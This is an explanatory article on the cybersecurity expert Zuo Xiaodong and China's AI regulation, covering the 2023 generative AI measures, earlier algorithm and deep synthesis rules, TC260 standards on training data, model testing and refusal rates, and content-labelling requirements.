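# Zuo Xiaodong on AI security standards and China's generative AI measures

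## Zuo Xiaodong's career and how China makes AI rules

Zuo Xiaodong (左晓栋) is a Chinese cybersecurity expert who has worked on strategy, legislation and technical standards, and publicly explains and defends China's data rules. The institutions behind those rules now also regulate artificial intelligence. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the drafting of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. A national committee, TC260, writes technical standards on how companies can comply. Both bodies use the word 安全, which covers "security" and "safety", so a Chinese standard on AI security may cover harmful content or emotional dependence on a chatbot as well as hacking.

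### Posts and public work

Zuo was vice-president of the China Information Security Research Institute by 18 November 2016, when China Daily's *Experts offer views on improved Web governance* (2016) gave that as his title. The legislature had approved the Cybersecurity Law eleven days earlier. In April 2021, Zuo signed *Lies and Truth about Data Security* (2021) with the same title and a second one, nonresident senior fellow at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a think tank. Xing's *US reports on security paint false picture* (2021) also identified him as the institute's vice-president that May. Neither post has a known end date, so both are best treated as positions he held in 2021.

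The fullest description of Zuo's official work comes from Chen Dongxiao, the president of SIIS, in the foreword to Zuo's report. Chen calls him "Dr." and a veteran of strategy formulation, law enactment and standard setting, but does not name a particular law, standard or committee. SIIS published the report, so Chen is a friendly source, but an outside observer takes a similar view. Trivium China's *CAC's supreme data security confidence* (2024) describes Zuo as one of the key architects of the rules for sending data out of China. The piece discusses an article he co-wrote for the CAC's magazine, which argued that China's system for cross-border data works and is superior.

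In the 2021 report, Zuo disputes how the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) read Chinese laws. In December 2020, DHS had warned American businesses against data services and equipment from firms linked to China. Its main legal claim was that Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law compels Chinese firms to turn over data to the state. Zuo replies that DHS quoted the law out of context. In his view, Article 7 is a statement of principle about citizens' duties, and Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect human rights. DHS also read Article 31 of the Cryptography Law as giving the state access to decryption keys, but Zuo says the article sets up a platform for publishing and looking up information about the industry.

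Zuo's argument is partly persuasive. Article 7, as he quotes it, concerns support for and cooperation with intelligence work and does not mention handing over data. Article 8 supports his case less, because it governs how the agencies behave and does not change the duty to cooperate. He also writes as an advocate, calling the advisory part of a smear campaign and devoting about a third of the report to American surveillance. He is therefore more reliable on what a provision is meant to do than on whether outsiders are right to worry about it.

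### From laws to technical documents

Chinese rules have different levels, which determine who issues them and how binding they are. China has issued more than 40 laws, regulations and policy requirements on data protection since 2015, according to *Data Security Standards Application Framework and Capacity Enhancement Program* (2024), translated by the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China (SESEC), a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry.

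Laws are the highest level of China's AI rules. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes them, and many of their articles are very general. For example, under the 2025 text of the Cybersecurity Law, the state advocates "honest, trustworthy, healthy, and civilized online conduct" (translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University), which is too general for a company to test a product against.

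Administrative regulations, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, come next. One example is the Regulations on Network Data Security Management. In *健全数据安全法律制度 筑牢网络数据安全防线*, Jiang explains that these regulations add detail to three laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

Below them are departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue alone or jointly, usually as "measures" or "provisions". According to the preamble to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the Chinese text of the Interim Measures, a CAC meeting approved the measures on 23 May 2023 and six other bodies agreed to them, including the ministries of education and public security.

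National standards, by contrast, contain technical requirements. Companies must follow standards marked GB, such as GB 46864 on removing information from electronic products, while standards marked GB/T are recommendations.

Recommended standards can have considerable influence in practice. The Personal Information Security Specification, GB/T 35273, took effect in May 2018, when China had no general law on personal information. *China's Personal Information Security Specification*, from DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, called it the effective centrepiece of the emerging system. TC260 is now revising it, and Li and Zhou, in *China proposes significant amendments to the National Standard on Personal Information Protection* (2026), expect the new text to shape enforcement even though it will not be binding. GB/T 35273 is voluntary, but according to SESEC's *Overview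 of Standards for Cross border Data Transfer* (2024), a firm that wants official certification of its personal information protection must comply with it.

TC260's technical documents are the lowest level. The best known are the Practice Guides, which the committee's secretariat organises and issues itself. The preface to *网络安全标准实践指南* (2021), a guide to classifying and grading data, describes the series as standards-related technical documents meant to publicise standards and give practical guidance. Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and Ant Group were among the companies that gave technical support for the 2021 guide.

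A guide can also be a first version of a national standard. A TC260 guide numbered for 2022 contains the certification requirements for processing personal information across borders. SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) lists a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 46068-2025.

### How a duty becomes a test

Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers of generative AI to take "effective measures" against discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data and run the service. The clause does not define "effective". Chinese departmental rules commonly leave such gaps, and standards exist largely to fill them.

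The rules on sending personal information abroad are an example. A company that relies on the official standard contract must file it with a report assessing the impact on personal information. SESEC identifies GB/T 39335-2020 as the guidance for carrying out that assessment.

The same process is still under way for internet-connected cameras, and more is known about the test. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) traces the process from November 2025, when the CAC published draft measures for a cybersecurity label on connected products, starting with consumer cameras. In March 2026 the TC260 secretariat issued a draft Practice Guide to serve as the basis for testing. Weeks later, a TC260 working group took up a proposal to turn the guide into a national standard. Under the proposal, a manufacturer would check a camera's hardware, software, communications, data security and handling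 of personal information, and the camera would reach one of three levels, "basic", "enhanced" or "leading".

A proposed TC260 guideline on the personal information of AI users also starts with broad principles, such as minimal collection, and then becomes specific. Users should have a one-click way to keep their data out of training and be able to reach it within four clicks, which anyone using the app can check. The guideline would also have providers ensure that deleted data no longer appear in a system's outputs. This is much harder to verify, because a tester would need to know which prompts might bring the data back.

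### TC260 and its procedure

TC260 is the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, under the Standardization Administration of China. Older documents use its former name, the information security committee. Government officials lead the committee. Hong's slides on data rules in mainland China, *内地数据安全和个人信息保护新发展* (2023), list a chairman from the Party's central cyberspace office and vice-chairmen from the CAC, the industry and police ministries, the state cryptography administration and a national security testing centre. The committee had 100 members and more than 650 member organisations, and the China Electronics Standardization Institute ran its secretariat. Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the CAC, was chairman by the committee's second meeting week of 2024 (SESEC, 2024) and still held the position in spring 2026.

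A senior official of the body that issues the measures also chairs the committee that writes the standards, which makes it easier to keep the two consistent. A TC260 standard is therefore a fair guide to what the regulator wants, even when it is voluntary.

Zuo is not on Hong's list of officers or the list of speakers at the committee's plenary session in March 2026. Neither list covers ordinary members or the people who draft individual standards, and Chen's remark about standard setting suggests that Zuo may have worked in one of those roles.

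A standard begins as a project proposal, which a working group reviews. SESEC reported that during one meeting week in 2021, the working groups reviewed 86 proposals and discussed 73 standards already in progress. Proposals can compete, as in the agenda in SESEC (2026), which lists two with the same title, on labelling network data, one marked as from "SG Hubei" and the other from "CERT".

Once a project has approval, a team writes the draft. According to DigiChina, the team for the Personal Information Security Specification had input from auditing and standards organisations, universities, internet companies and research units of government ministries. Companies therefore help write the standards they will have to follow. This probably makes the requirements more workable, and it gives large firms a say that small ones lack.

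The draft goes back to the working group and then out for public comment. The current revision of GB/T 35273, for example, was on the data security group's agenda as a draft for comments in the week of 31 March 2026, and it already had a national project number. TC260 opened it for public comment on 17 June, about eleven weeks later. After the comment period, the drafters revise the text and submit it for approval, and the national standards authorities publish it. SESEC counted more than 400 published TC260 standards and over 80 in development by April 2026.

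### The AI security working group in 2026

TC260 formally set up WG9, a working group for AI security, at meetings in Zhuhai from 31 March to 3 April 2026. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs the group. Its 89 member organisations include the Chinese businesses of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. According to SESEC, the group's first meeting covered a framework for AI security standards, eight new proposals, five standards in development and two translations into foreign languages.

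The proposals on the agenda cover large models in government, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating other software), code generation, secure training corpora and the detection of AI-generated content. Drafts further along deal with minors' use of AI and how to grade the security of AI applications. Most of these are ordinary technical projects, but two of the group's standards are to be mandatory, and those have attracted the most argument.

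One of them covers "anthropomorphic" services, meaning AI that interacts with users in a human-like way. The CAC published draft measures on such services in December 2025, and the plan was to develop the standard in parallel. But the CAC issued the final measures in April 2026, before the standard was finished, and the drafters now have to revise it heavily to match. The standard is supposed to make the duties in the measures testable. The group's leaders expect it to be approved for publication in April 2027, a year after the measures were issued. Participants have also questioned how a standard can prevent over-reliance on AI, and how users should be able to delete what a system remembers about them.

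The other mandatory standard covers AI agents that run on phones, computers and wearable devices or in the cloud. The CAC proposed it, and China Mobile leads the drafting. Its requirements include rules on an agent's identity, its permission to use other tools, human intervention in high-risk operations and emergency shutdown. Some of those involved object that nobody has settled what counts as an agent, and that binding rules on such a new technology could hold back innovation. The first objection seems stronger, because firms need to know whether a mandatory standard applies to them, whereas they can ignore a recommended one if they are unsure.

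### Expert interpretations as evidence

When a Chinese regulator issues an important rule, signed articles explaining it often appear alongside it. These articles are called expert interpretations (专家解读), and the regulator often publishes them itself. Local governments also republish them. For example, Jiang's article on the network data regulations is on the website of the government of Mengcheng, a county in Anhui province.

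That article is fairly typical of the form. Jiang opens by stressing the great significance of the regulations and cites Xi Jinping on data security. The useful part explains how the regulations develop the laws above them, for example on consent, on risk assessments for important data (data whose leak or misuse could harm national security or the public) and on the conditions for sending personal information abroad. Readers learn which problems the regulations address and where each provision comes from, which the regulations' own text does not always make clear.

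The official question-and-answer text on the Interim Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, has no individual author. It gives the official reasons for the measures, but on their scope it repeats Article 2 almost word for word. An expert has more freedom to explain why a clause takes the form it does, or what it is likely to mean in an unclear case. But an expert's signed article has less authority, because it is one person's opinion and does not bind the regulator, a court or a company.

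Commentary that the regulator publishes is also not independent criticism, because its author is unlikely to call the rule a mistake and may have helped write it. Zuo has worked for years on China's cybersecurity laws and standards, so he should know what their drafters intended. That closeness is much less useful when he judges the results. In his co-written article on cross-border data, for example, he praised a system he helped design, in the magazine of the agency that runs it. His explanation of how that system should work deserves attention, but his view that it is superior needs support from someone with less of a stake in it.

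## Zuo's reading of the generative AI measures and earlier algorithm rules

China already had two sets of rules on algorithms when it began to regulate generative AI. Rules in force since March 2022 cover the algorithms that select what an app shows its users. Rules in force since January 2023 cover "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using algorithms such as deep learning to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The Interim Measures rely on both. An essay from CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, describes the three sets of rules as interconnected and as the most targeted AI rules China had issued by then. No article, interview or talk has been found in which Zuo discusses any of them or the new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, and the official arguments for the rules are not evidence of his view.

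### Recommendation algorithms and the off switch

The CAC published a draft of the algorithm rules in August 2021. The industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator joined it in issuing the final version that December, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

The rules (*互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定*) cover more than recommendation. Article 2 includes algorithms that personalise a feed, rank items, search and filter, make scheduling decisions such as assigning orders to couriers, or generate or synthesise content. A service that wrote text for its users was therefore an "algorithmic recommendation service" in Chinese law more than a year before the Interim Measures.

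The best-known provision, in Article 17, requires a provider to offer either results that ignore the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendation off. When a user turns it off, the provider must stop at once. Users can also choose or delete the tags the service attaches to them, such as "new parent" or "football fan".

*Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a Chinese article translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, presents this right as a world first but warns of difficulties in applying it. One difficulty is that the definition of recommendation also covers ranking and filtering, so a video app that switched all of it off could not choose which of its millions of clips to show first. Users can realistically expect a feed that ignores their history but is still sorted by an algorithm.

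Algorithm filing has mattered more for AI companies. A provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must register its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of starting the service. It submits information including the type of algorithm, the field of use and a security self-assessment report. The CAC then issues a filing number, which the provider must display. Formally, this is registration and not a licence, because the company files after launching.

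The Cyberspace Administration of China published *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, an explanation of the rules with no named author, two days after they took effect. It describes filing as a flexible form of governance that gives the regulator information, informs the public and encourages companies to govern themselves. The claim about self-governance is the least certain, because a company that has to assess its own algorithm may well find problems but also has a reason to understate them.

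Much of the rest has little to do with public opinion. Providers may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Separate articles protect minors, older people, consumers, and workers whose shifts and pay depend on an algorithm. Consumers should not face unreasonable price differences because of their habits.

### Deep synthesis

Three agencies signed the deep synthesis provisions (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*) on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The definition of deep synthesis includes text generation and question-and-answer dialogue, so the provisions covered chatbots from the start, along with the more obvious targets of face-swapping and voice-cloning.

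The provisions put duties on both the company that offers a service and the company that supplies its technology. The service provider must verify users' real identities before letting them publish, review what users enter and what the system produces, and have a way to correct rumours. Both companies must manage the security of their training data. Services able to influence public opinion must file their algorithms under the 2022 rules, as must their technical suppliers. The provisions also require synthetic content to be labelled.

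The provisions go further for faces and voices. If someone uses an app to put a colleague's face into a film clip, the app must prompt the user to inform the colleague and obtain separate consent. But the app does not have to check that the colleague agreed, so the protection depends largely on the user's honesty.

Companies soon applied these rules to general chatbots. On 31 July 2023, about two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the permits they needed in China and referred them to the deep synthesis provisions. Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan of the law firm Han Kun quote its notice in a 2023 analysis.

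### What changed between the draft and the final measures

The CAC published its draft generative AI measures on 11 April 2023 and the final text on 13 July. Cai Peng of the law firm Zhong Lun compared the two versions in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*. The main differences are as follows.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Using generative AI to provide content-generating services to the public in China; development and use without such a service are exempt |
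| Quality of training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve data on the same four points |
| Filing and security assessment | All services to the public | Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Prohibited output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Stop generating and spreading it, correct the problem, for example by retraining, and report it |
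| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | No such clause |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warning; in serious cases, suspension or termination of the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warning; in serious cases, suspension of the service |

The change on training data was probably the most important for developers. No developer can guarantee that billions of web pages are true, and much training data, such as novels and arguments, is not true or false in that sense. Under the draft, a single false document could arguably have put a provider in breach. Under the final text, compliance depends on the provider's effort, and technical standards show how much is enough. The final text kept the duties to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis for using personal information.

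The final version has milder penalties, though the difference is smaller than the table suggests. In a 2023 briefing, PwC interprets the removal of the fine and of termination as a preference for guiding companies to correct themselves first. That interpretation is fair but incomplete, because Article 21 refers most breaches to other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, which have their own fines. According to an analysis listed by NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, the amendment to that law in force since 1 January 2026 raises penalties for a range of violations. A provider whose conduct also breaks the Cybersecurity Law may therefore face a higher fine than in 2023, even though the Interim Measures are unchanged.

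Some other deletions also changed less than they seem to. The final measures dropped the identity clause, but a chatbot is still a deep synthesis service, and the deep synthesis provisions have their own identity check. Article 17 of the final measures directs providers to the 2022 filing system rather than creating a new one. Xie and Zhao regard that filing, together with the security assessment, as the core regulatory requirement for generative AI products.

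Even so, the rules clearly became lighter overall between the draft and the final version. Cai finds the final duties more restrained, and Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin, also of Han Kun, see more tolerance of a technology that is still immature. All of these lawyers advise companies, so they have a practical interest in the rules but are also naturally inclined to favor lighter ones.

### A model for staff and a model for the public

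Under the third paragraph of Article 2, the Interim Measures do not cover companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. For example, an insurer that installs a language model only for its employees to summarise claims does not have to file an algorithm or meet the measures' rules on training data. Duan and colleagues expected this to reassure many companies that wanted to use generative AI internally, and thought the exemption for research would greatly reduce the burden on developers.

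If the claims contain medical details, the insurer is still subject to the Personal Information Protection Law, whether the reader is a customer or a clerk.

If the insurer then puts the same model on its website, where anyone in China can ask it about policies, the insurer becomes a provider. It is responsible for what the model generates, and it must handle complaints and use lawful training data. It must also file the algorithm and carry out a security assessment if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. An insurance helpdesk seems unlikely to mobilise people, but a general chatbot that also answers questions about politics might, and the measures do not define the boundary between the two.

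The model is the same in both cases. Under Article 2, whether the measures apply depends on who can use the service. That test is fairly easy to apply, and most companies will know whether they are covered. Compliance is harder for a firm that starts with an internal tool and opens it to the public later. The training-data duties cover how a provider trained its model, and the insurer may have done that years earlier, when it was exempt and the measures gave it no reason to keep records, though a cautious company would presumably have kept them anyway.

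The measures do not define "public" either. A university that gives a chatbot to 40,000 students, or a developer that sells access to its model only to other businesses, could argue that it does not serve the public. The developer's argument is weaker than it looks, because Article 22 counts a service offered through a programming interface as a generative AI service.

### Equal weight on development and security

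Article 3 of *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* commits the state to "placing equal weight on development and security" (发展和安全并重), meaning that regulators should promote the industry and limit its risks without treating either aim as secondary. The article also calls for rules that vary with the type and level of risk, and for supervision that is "inclusive and prudent", a common phrase in Chinese policy for giving a new industry some room before regulating it strictly.

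The principle is older than the measures. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 had a version of it for network security and information technology, and the CAC's 2022 explanation names it as one of four principles behind the algorithm rules. That explanation also contains the fullest official argument for it, which has roughly these steps:

1. Algorithms are valuable. They help people find useful information and make better use of data and hardware, and China has some leading advantages in the new industrial revolution that it should use.
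2. They also cause problems, including discrimination, decisions that nobody can explain, and "information cocoons", in which people mostly see what they already like. The digital economy will not develop healthily unless someone deals with these.
3. The risks differ between services, so regulators can put special duties on the riskier ones and avoid a single rule for all.
4. With flexible tools such as filing, regulators can therefore improve security without giving up development.

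Few people would dispute the first step, and the second is plausible. *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (Gong, August 2023) gives fraud as an example of the risks of generative AI, and fraudulent products can make it harder for honest companies to sell theirs. The argument depends most on the third step, which is also the weakest. The rules mainly distinguish services by whether they can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which the CAC's explanation treats as a matter of national security. A model for designing molecules would count as low-risk by that measure, even if it could help someone make a poison.

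The principle also doesn't help an official decide what to do when the aims conflict, as when a test would delay a product by six months. The changes to the draft are more informative than the slogan. In 2023 the CAC relaxed several duties that would have been expensive for developers, such as guaranteeing the truth of training data, but it kept the requirement that generated content uphold core socialist values.

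Officials used similar language two years later. China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025) reported that Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the legislature's legal affairs commission, presented the amendment as a further attempt to balance AI development and security. The legislature's standing committee passed it on 28 October 2025. The amendment gave the law its first article on AI, according to Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025). HKU's *China AI Governance Triangle* (2025) translates the opening of the new Article 20, under which the state "supports basic theoretical research and key technologies" in AI and promotes data resources and computing infrastructure. The article then turns to ethical norms, risk monitoring and supervision. It puts no duty on any company, so for now it mostly gives later,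 more specific rules a basis in law.

### Are the rules too lenient?

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that China's rules favour growth and do more to help its AI companies than to hinder them. Many foreign observers had worried that the rules would hold these companies back.

She starts from the idea that a law can change behaviour through the message it sends, apart from any penalty. Through the Interim Measures, the government signalled to companies and investors that it wanted the industry to grow, which helped the various parties coordinate around that aim. But she thinks the measures and several local AI laws offered the Chinese public little protection. This lenient approach may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over European and American rivals, but regulation could fall behind the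 technology, and the gap could lead to accidents or even disasters.

The drafting history supports the first half of this. Almost every change in the table above made the rules easier on providers, and the final text added articles encouraging innovation and shared computing power. It is less clear that the public got little protection. Providers have to respond to complaints, correct unlawful output and limit what they do with users' data, and the app store removals of July 2023 show that the rules could keep products off the market. But these duties protect people only if the authorities enforce them, and Zhang's doubt is partly about how willing they are to do so.

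Her warning about accidents is harder to test because the worst cases would be rare, but there is some support for it in the text of the measures. They do not expressly require a developer to find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They also exempt companies that train and use a very powerful model only internally. That exemption relieved ordinary businesses in 2023, but it also covers the laboratories where a new and dangerous ability would first appear.

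China has added rules since Zhang wrote in 2024. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists content labelling, AI ethics and human-like AI services alongside the three older subjects, and argues that separate rules for each technology let regulators respond faster. The timing of the generative AI rules gives this some support, since the CAC published a draft less than five months after ChatGPT appeared and the final measures were in force within nine. But this method works best for products the public can already see, and it offers much less protection against a serious accident with an unreleased model.

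### Or mainly about content?

Another objection is that "security" in these rules mostly means control of what people can read. Under Article 4, providers must uphold core socialist values and may not generate content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the national image. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, from July 2023, says the measures' primary purpose is to assert control, but also that the revisions left space for development. *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* finds that the measures particularly target risks from information content, and that their provisions reflect a tension between controlling risk and encouraging innovation.

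An April 2026 China Daily commentary supporting the measures also describes them as focusing on services, particularly content security, but considers this a strength because it leaves developers free to improve the underlying models. The two sides disagree about whether it makes sense to put the burden on services.

The defence works better for a company building a model to inspect machine parts than for one building a general chatbot. The first gains a good deal from rules that concentrate on public services. The chatbot company cannot separate the model from its content so easily, because it has to make the model avoid prohibited answers to an almost unlimited range of questions, and may do so partly by changing the training data or the model itself.

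The objection is largely right about the strictest duties. Whether a service must file and undergo a security assessment depends on its influence on public opinion, and the ban on political content remained after a revision softened much else. But Article 4, which contains that ban, also covers discrimination, trade secrets and people's physical and mental health. The objection doesn't contradict Zhang's, because the text of the Interim Measures allows a chatbot to face strict limits on what it tells users about politics while its developer faces few specific tests for other dangers.

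## Standards for training data, model testing and content labels

The Interim Measures require lawful, better-quality training data, and the deep synthesis provisions require labels on synthetic content. Neither sets a limit on how much harmful material a dataset may contain, or a minimum size for a label. National standards now cover both subjects. GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard on the security of generative AI services, and GB 45438-2025 is a mandatory standard on labels. Zuo's documented work is on standards for important data, which is a different subject.

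### Zuo and important data

By November 2023 Zuo was at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei. He is the fourth author of a paper by Chen, Peng and colleagues (2023), *Design of national standard for important data security*, which explains a draft national standard for handling important data securely. TC260 organised the project and USTC led the drafting, so Zuo probably either worked on the draft or was close to the people who did. The paper covers the draft's background, principles and main content, and predicts that the standard will significantly affect how China protects important data. Some of its authors, including Zuo, were at USTC, so this prediction is not an independent assessment.

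Chen and colleagues call the draft China's second national standard on protecting important data. The first was presumably the standard on identifying such data, because a company must know which data are important before it can give them special treatment. No source has been found that names Zuo as a drafter of the identification standard.

Work on that standard began in April 2021, and drafts dated January, March and May 2022 followed, according to a 2024 note by CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security controls. Companies watched closely because they usually have heavier duties for important data and need a regulator's consent before sending it abroad, as Linklaters' *China's standard bearers flag what data is critical. Almost* (2022) explains.

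The drafts moved from describing important data sector by sector towards general factors for identifying it. The January 2022 version excluded personal information itself, but statistics derived from very large amounts of it could still count as important data.

The rules for identifying important data became an annex to GB/T 43697-2024, a broader standard on classifying and grading data, as Linklaters' *China: Guidelines on data classification and important data identification adopted* (2024) reports. TC260 never issued them separately. The standard came out on 15 March 2024 and took effect that October.

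Huld's *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of "Important" Data* describes the standard's three levels of data, "core", "important" and "general". The level depends on what a leak or misuse could harm and how badly. Data that affect only one company or individual citizens are generally not important data. A hospital's appointment list would therefore normally be general data, although personal information law still protects it. Genetic records covering much of a region's population could be important data, because they describe a whole group.

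Most cases fall between those two, and the definition gives little help with them. DLA Piper's *China's free trade zone negative lists* (2026) calls it notoriously broad and finds that most industry guidance remains high-level. Companies still have to identify their own important data, and they can make expensive mistakes either by protecting ordinary records too heavily or by sending important ones abroad without permission.

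Numerical tests would help firms identify important data, because a firm can count its records much more easily than it can judge their effect on national security. In June 2026 six agencies, including the CAC and the central bank, published a guide for financial information services. Duan Zhichao and colleagues at Han Kun (2026) say it gives fairly clear figures for when a body of personal information may become important data. But the guide covers only one industry, and an AI developer may collect data from dozens.

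AI training adds a further difficulty because developers combine sources that may each be harmless on their own. *Research on the Standardization of Data Security Risk Assessment* (Yi and Yang, 2026) proposes a standard assessment for generative AI. Legal, industry or technical conditions would trigger the assessment, which would cover a developer's data processing, management rules, technical safeguards and protection of personal information. It could at least make developers look at the combined dataset, but it would still depend on them knowing what counts as important data.

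### Personal information and consent

China's Personal Information Protection Law generally requires consent or another legal basis for using someone's data. It also lets companies use information that is already public "within a reasonable scope". Developers who train models on web pages would like to rely on that exception, but its limits are unclear.

*The Challenge of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Personal Information Protection* argues that these rules fit generative AI badly. Because a language model is a "black box", its developer can hardly give people the information that valid consent requires. The article also gives reasons to doubt that training stays within a reasonable scope, judged either by the purpose for which the data was made public or by the context. For example, a person who posts a phone number to sell a bicycle has not obviously agreed to the number's use in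 a chatbot. The article proposes adapting the consent rules for generative AI and writing new rules for public information.

The point about public information is more convincing. A developer can tell people that it will train a model on their messages even if it cannot explain every calculation inside the model. The larger obstacle to consent is that a crawl of the web may contain the names of millions of people whom the developer cannot contact. Relaxing the consent rules would solve the developer's problem, but those people would then depend on filtering to keep their details out of the model's answers.

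The 2025 security standard is stricter than the article recommends. According to the translators' note to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the standard adds detail on how to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission.

No comment by Zuo has been found on personal or important data in AI training or on this standard, and whether he helped draft it is unconfirmed.

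### How a provider checks its data

The standard began as TC260-003, a TC260 technical document issued on 29 February 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the national standards body published the final version, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. A companion standard, SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), took effect the same day. It has separate requirements for pre-training, when a model learns from a very large general dataset, and for fine-tuning, when developers adjust the model with a smaller dataset.

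The main standard has about five pages of requirements for training data, the model and the security measures around the service. An annex of reference methods for assessment is more than twice as long. The annex is "informative", which means it offers guidance rather than requirements.

The figures below come from TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), where the basic procedure is easiest to follow. A provider preparing a service now has to work from the 2025 text instead.

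1. Before collecting data from a source, the provider assesses the source. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not collect from there.
2. After collecting, it checks the data again. If the share is above 5%, it may not train on them.
3. It keeps evidence of its right to use the data, such as an open-source licence, a purchase contract, a record of its own collection or the user's authorisation.
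4. It filters the data with keywords, automatic classifiers and human checks. It also looks for copyright problems and obtains consent, or has another legal basis, for personal information. Sensitive personal information needs separate consent.
5. It samples the finished dataset. People review at least 4,000 random items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. Keywords and classifiers check a separate sample of at least 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must be acceptable.

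Suppose a provider wants to train a model on posts from an entertainment forum and samples 1,000 of them. It finds 20 that are illegal and 50 that hype celebrity scandals, which Chinese rules on online content class as unhealthy. Together these are 7% of the sample, so the forum fails the check, even though only 2% of the posts are illegal. With only 10 scandal posts, the total would be 3% and the forum would pass. The provider still could not use the forum if its operator had barred web crawlers from copying it.

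A random sample of 4,000 measures common problems well but is poor at finding rare ones. If one document in 100,000 contained instructions for making a weapon, a sample of that size would include none of them about 96% of the time. A dataset of a billion documents would contain about 10,000. Keyword filters may catch some of these, but only if someone has thought of the right words. The percentages therefore measure a dataset's general quality better than the risk from its worst material.

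### Test questions and refusals

The provider must also test the model's output. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of people's rights. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them. Each test must use at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

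Two further tests measure refusals. In one, the model must refuse at least 95% of questions that it should decline. In the other, it may refuse no more than 5% of questions that it should answer, including ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. With 300 questions in each test, the model could make up to 15 errors on either one and still pass.

The second test prevents a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything political. A model might have to decline a request for a separatist slogan but explain how the National People's Congress works. The test does not measure whether that explanation is frank. CSET notes that the document's guidance on answering political and historical questions is specific to China's heavily censored internet, while risks such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information are recognised internationally.

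Mistakes within a test also count roughly equally under the limits. A mildly biased job advertisement and a useful answer about making a poison would each count as one unacceptable answer, though the second could do far more harm. A 90% pass rate may be reasonable for mild bias but would be dangerously low for answers about making poisons.

### Will companies follow the data standard?

CSET considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models quickly.

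The standard is voluntary, but its link to approval gives it some force. Under the 2024 document, providers that had to file a service first carried out the assessment and submitted the results. A company could in theory ignore the document, but would then have had to show the regulator in some other way that its service was secure. Companies therefore have a strong reason to run the tests before launch, but a weaker one to repeat them after every update.

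Enforcement is also likely to be uneven. An official can type test questions into a chatbot and count the refusals, but needs the company's records or access to its dataset to check whether it excluded a forum from the training data. CSET's doubt therefore applies most strongly to the rules on sources and consent, which are also the ones that protect people whose data was used to train the model.

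### What the label rules require

DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) already provided for labels. Article 16 of the final provisions requires a technical label that does not interfere with use. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where content could confuse or mislead the public, as with human-like text, imitated voices and generated faces.

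In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other agencies issued more detailed rules, the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The measures and SAMR's mandatory standard, *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), took effect on 1 September 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025), they implement labelling duties already in the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI.

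An explicit label is a mark that users can readily perceive, such as the words "AI-generated" on a picture. On images and video, the height of the text must be at least 5% of the shortest side of the frame. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. An implicit label is stored in the file's data, where users do not readily notice it. It records that the content is synthetic and includes a reference number and the company that produced the content. The measures encourage companies to add a digital watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself, but do not require one.

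No comment by Zuo on the labelling rules has been found.

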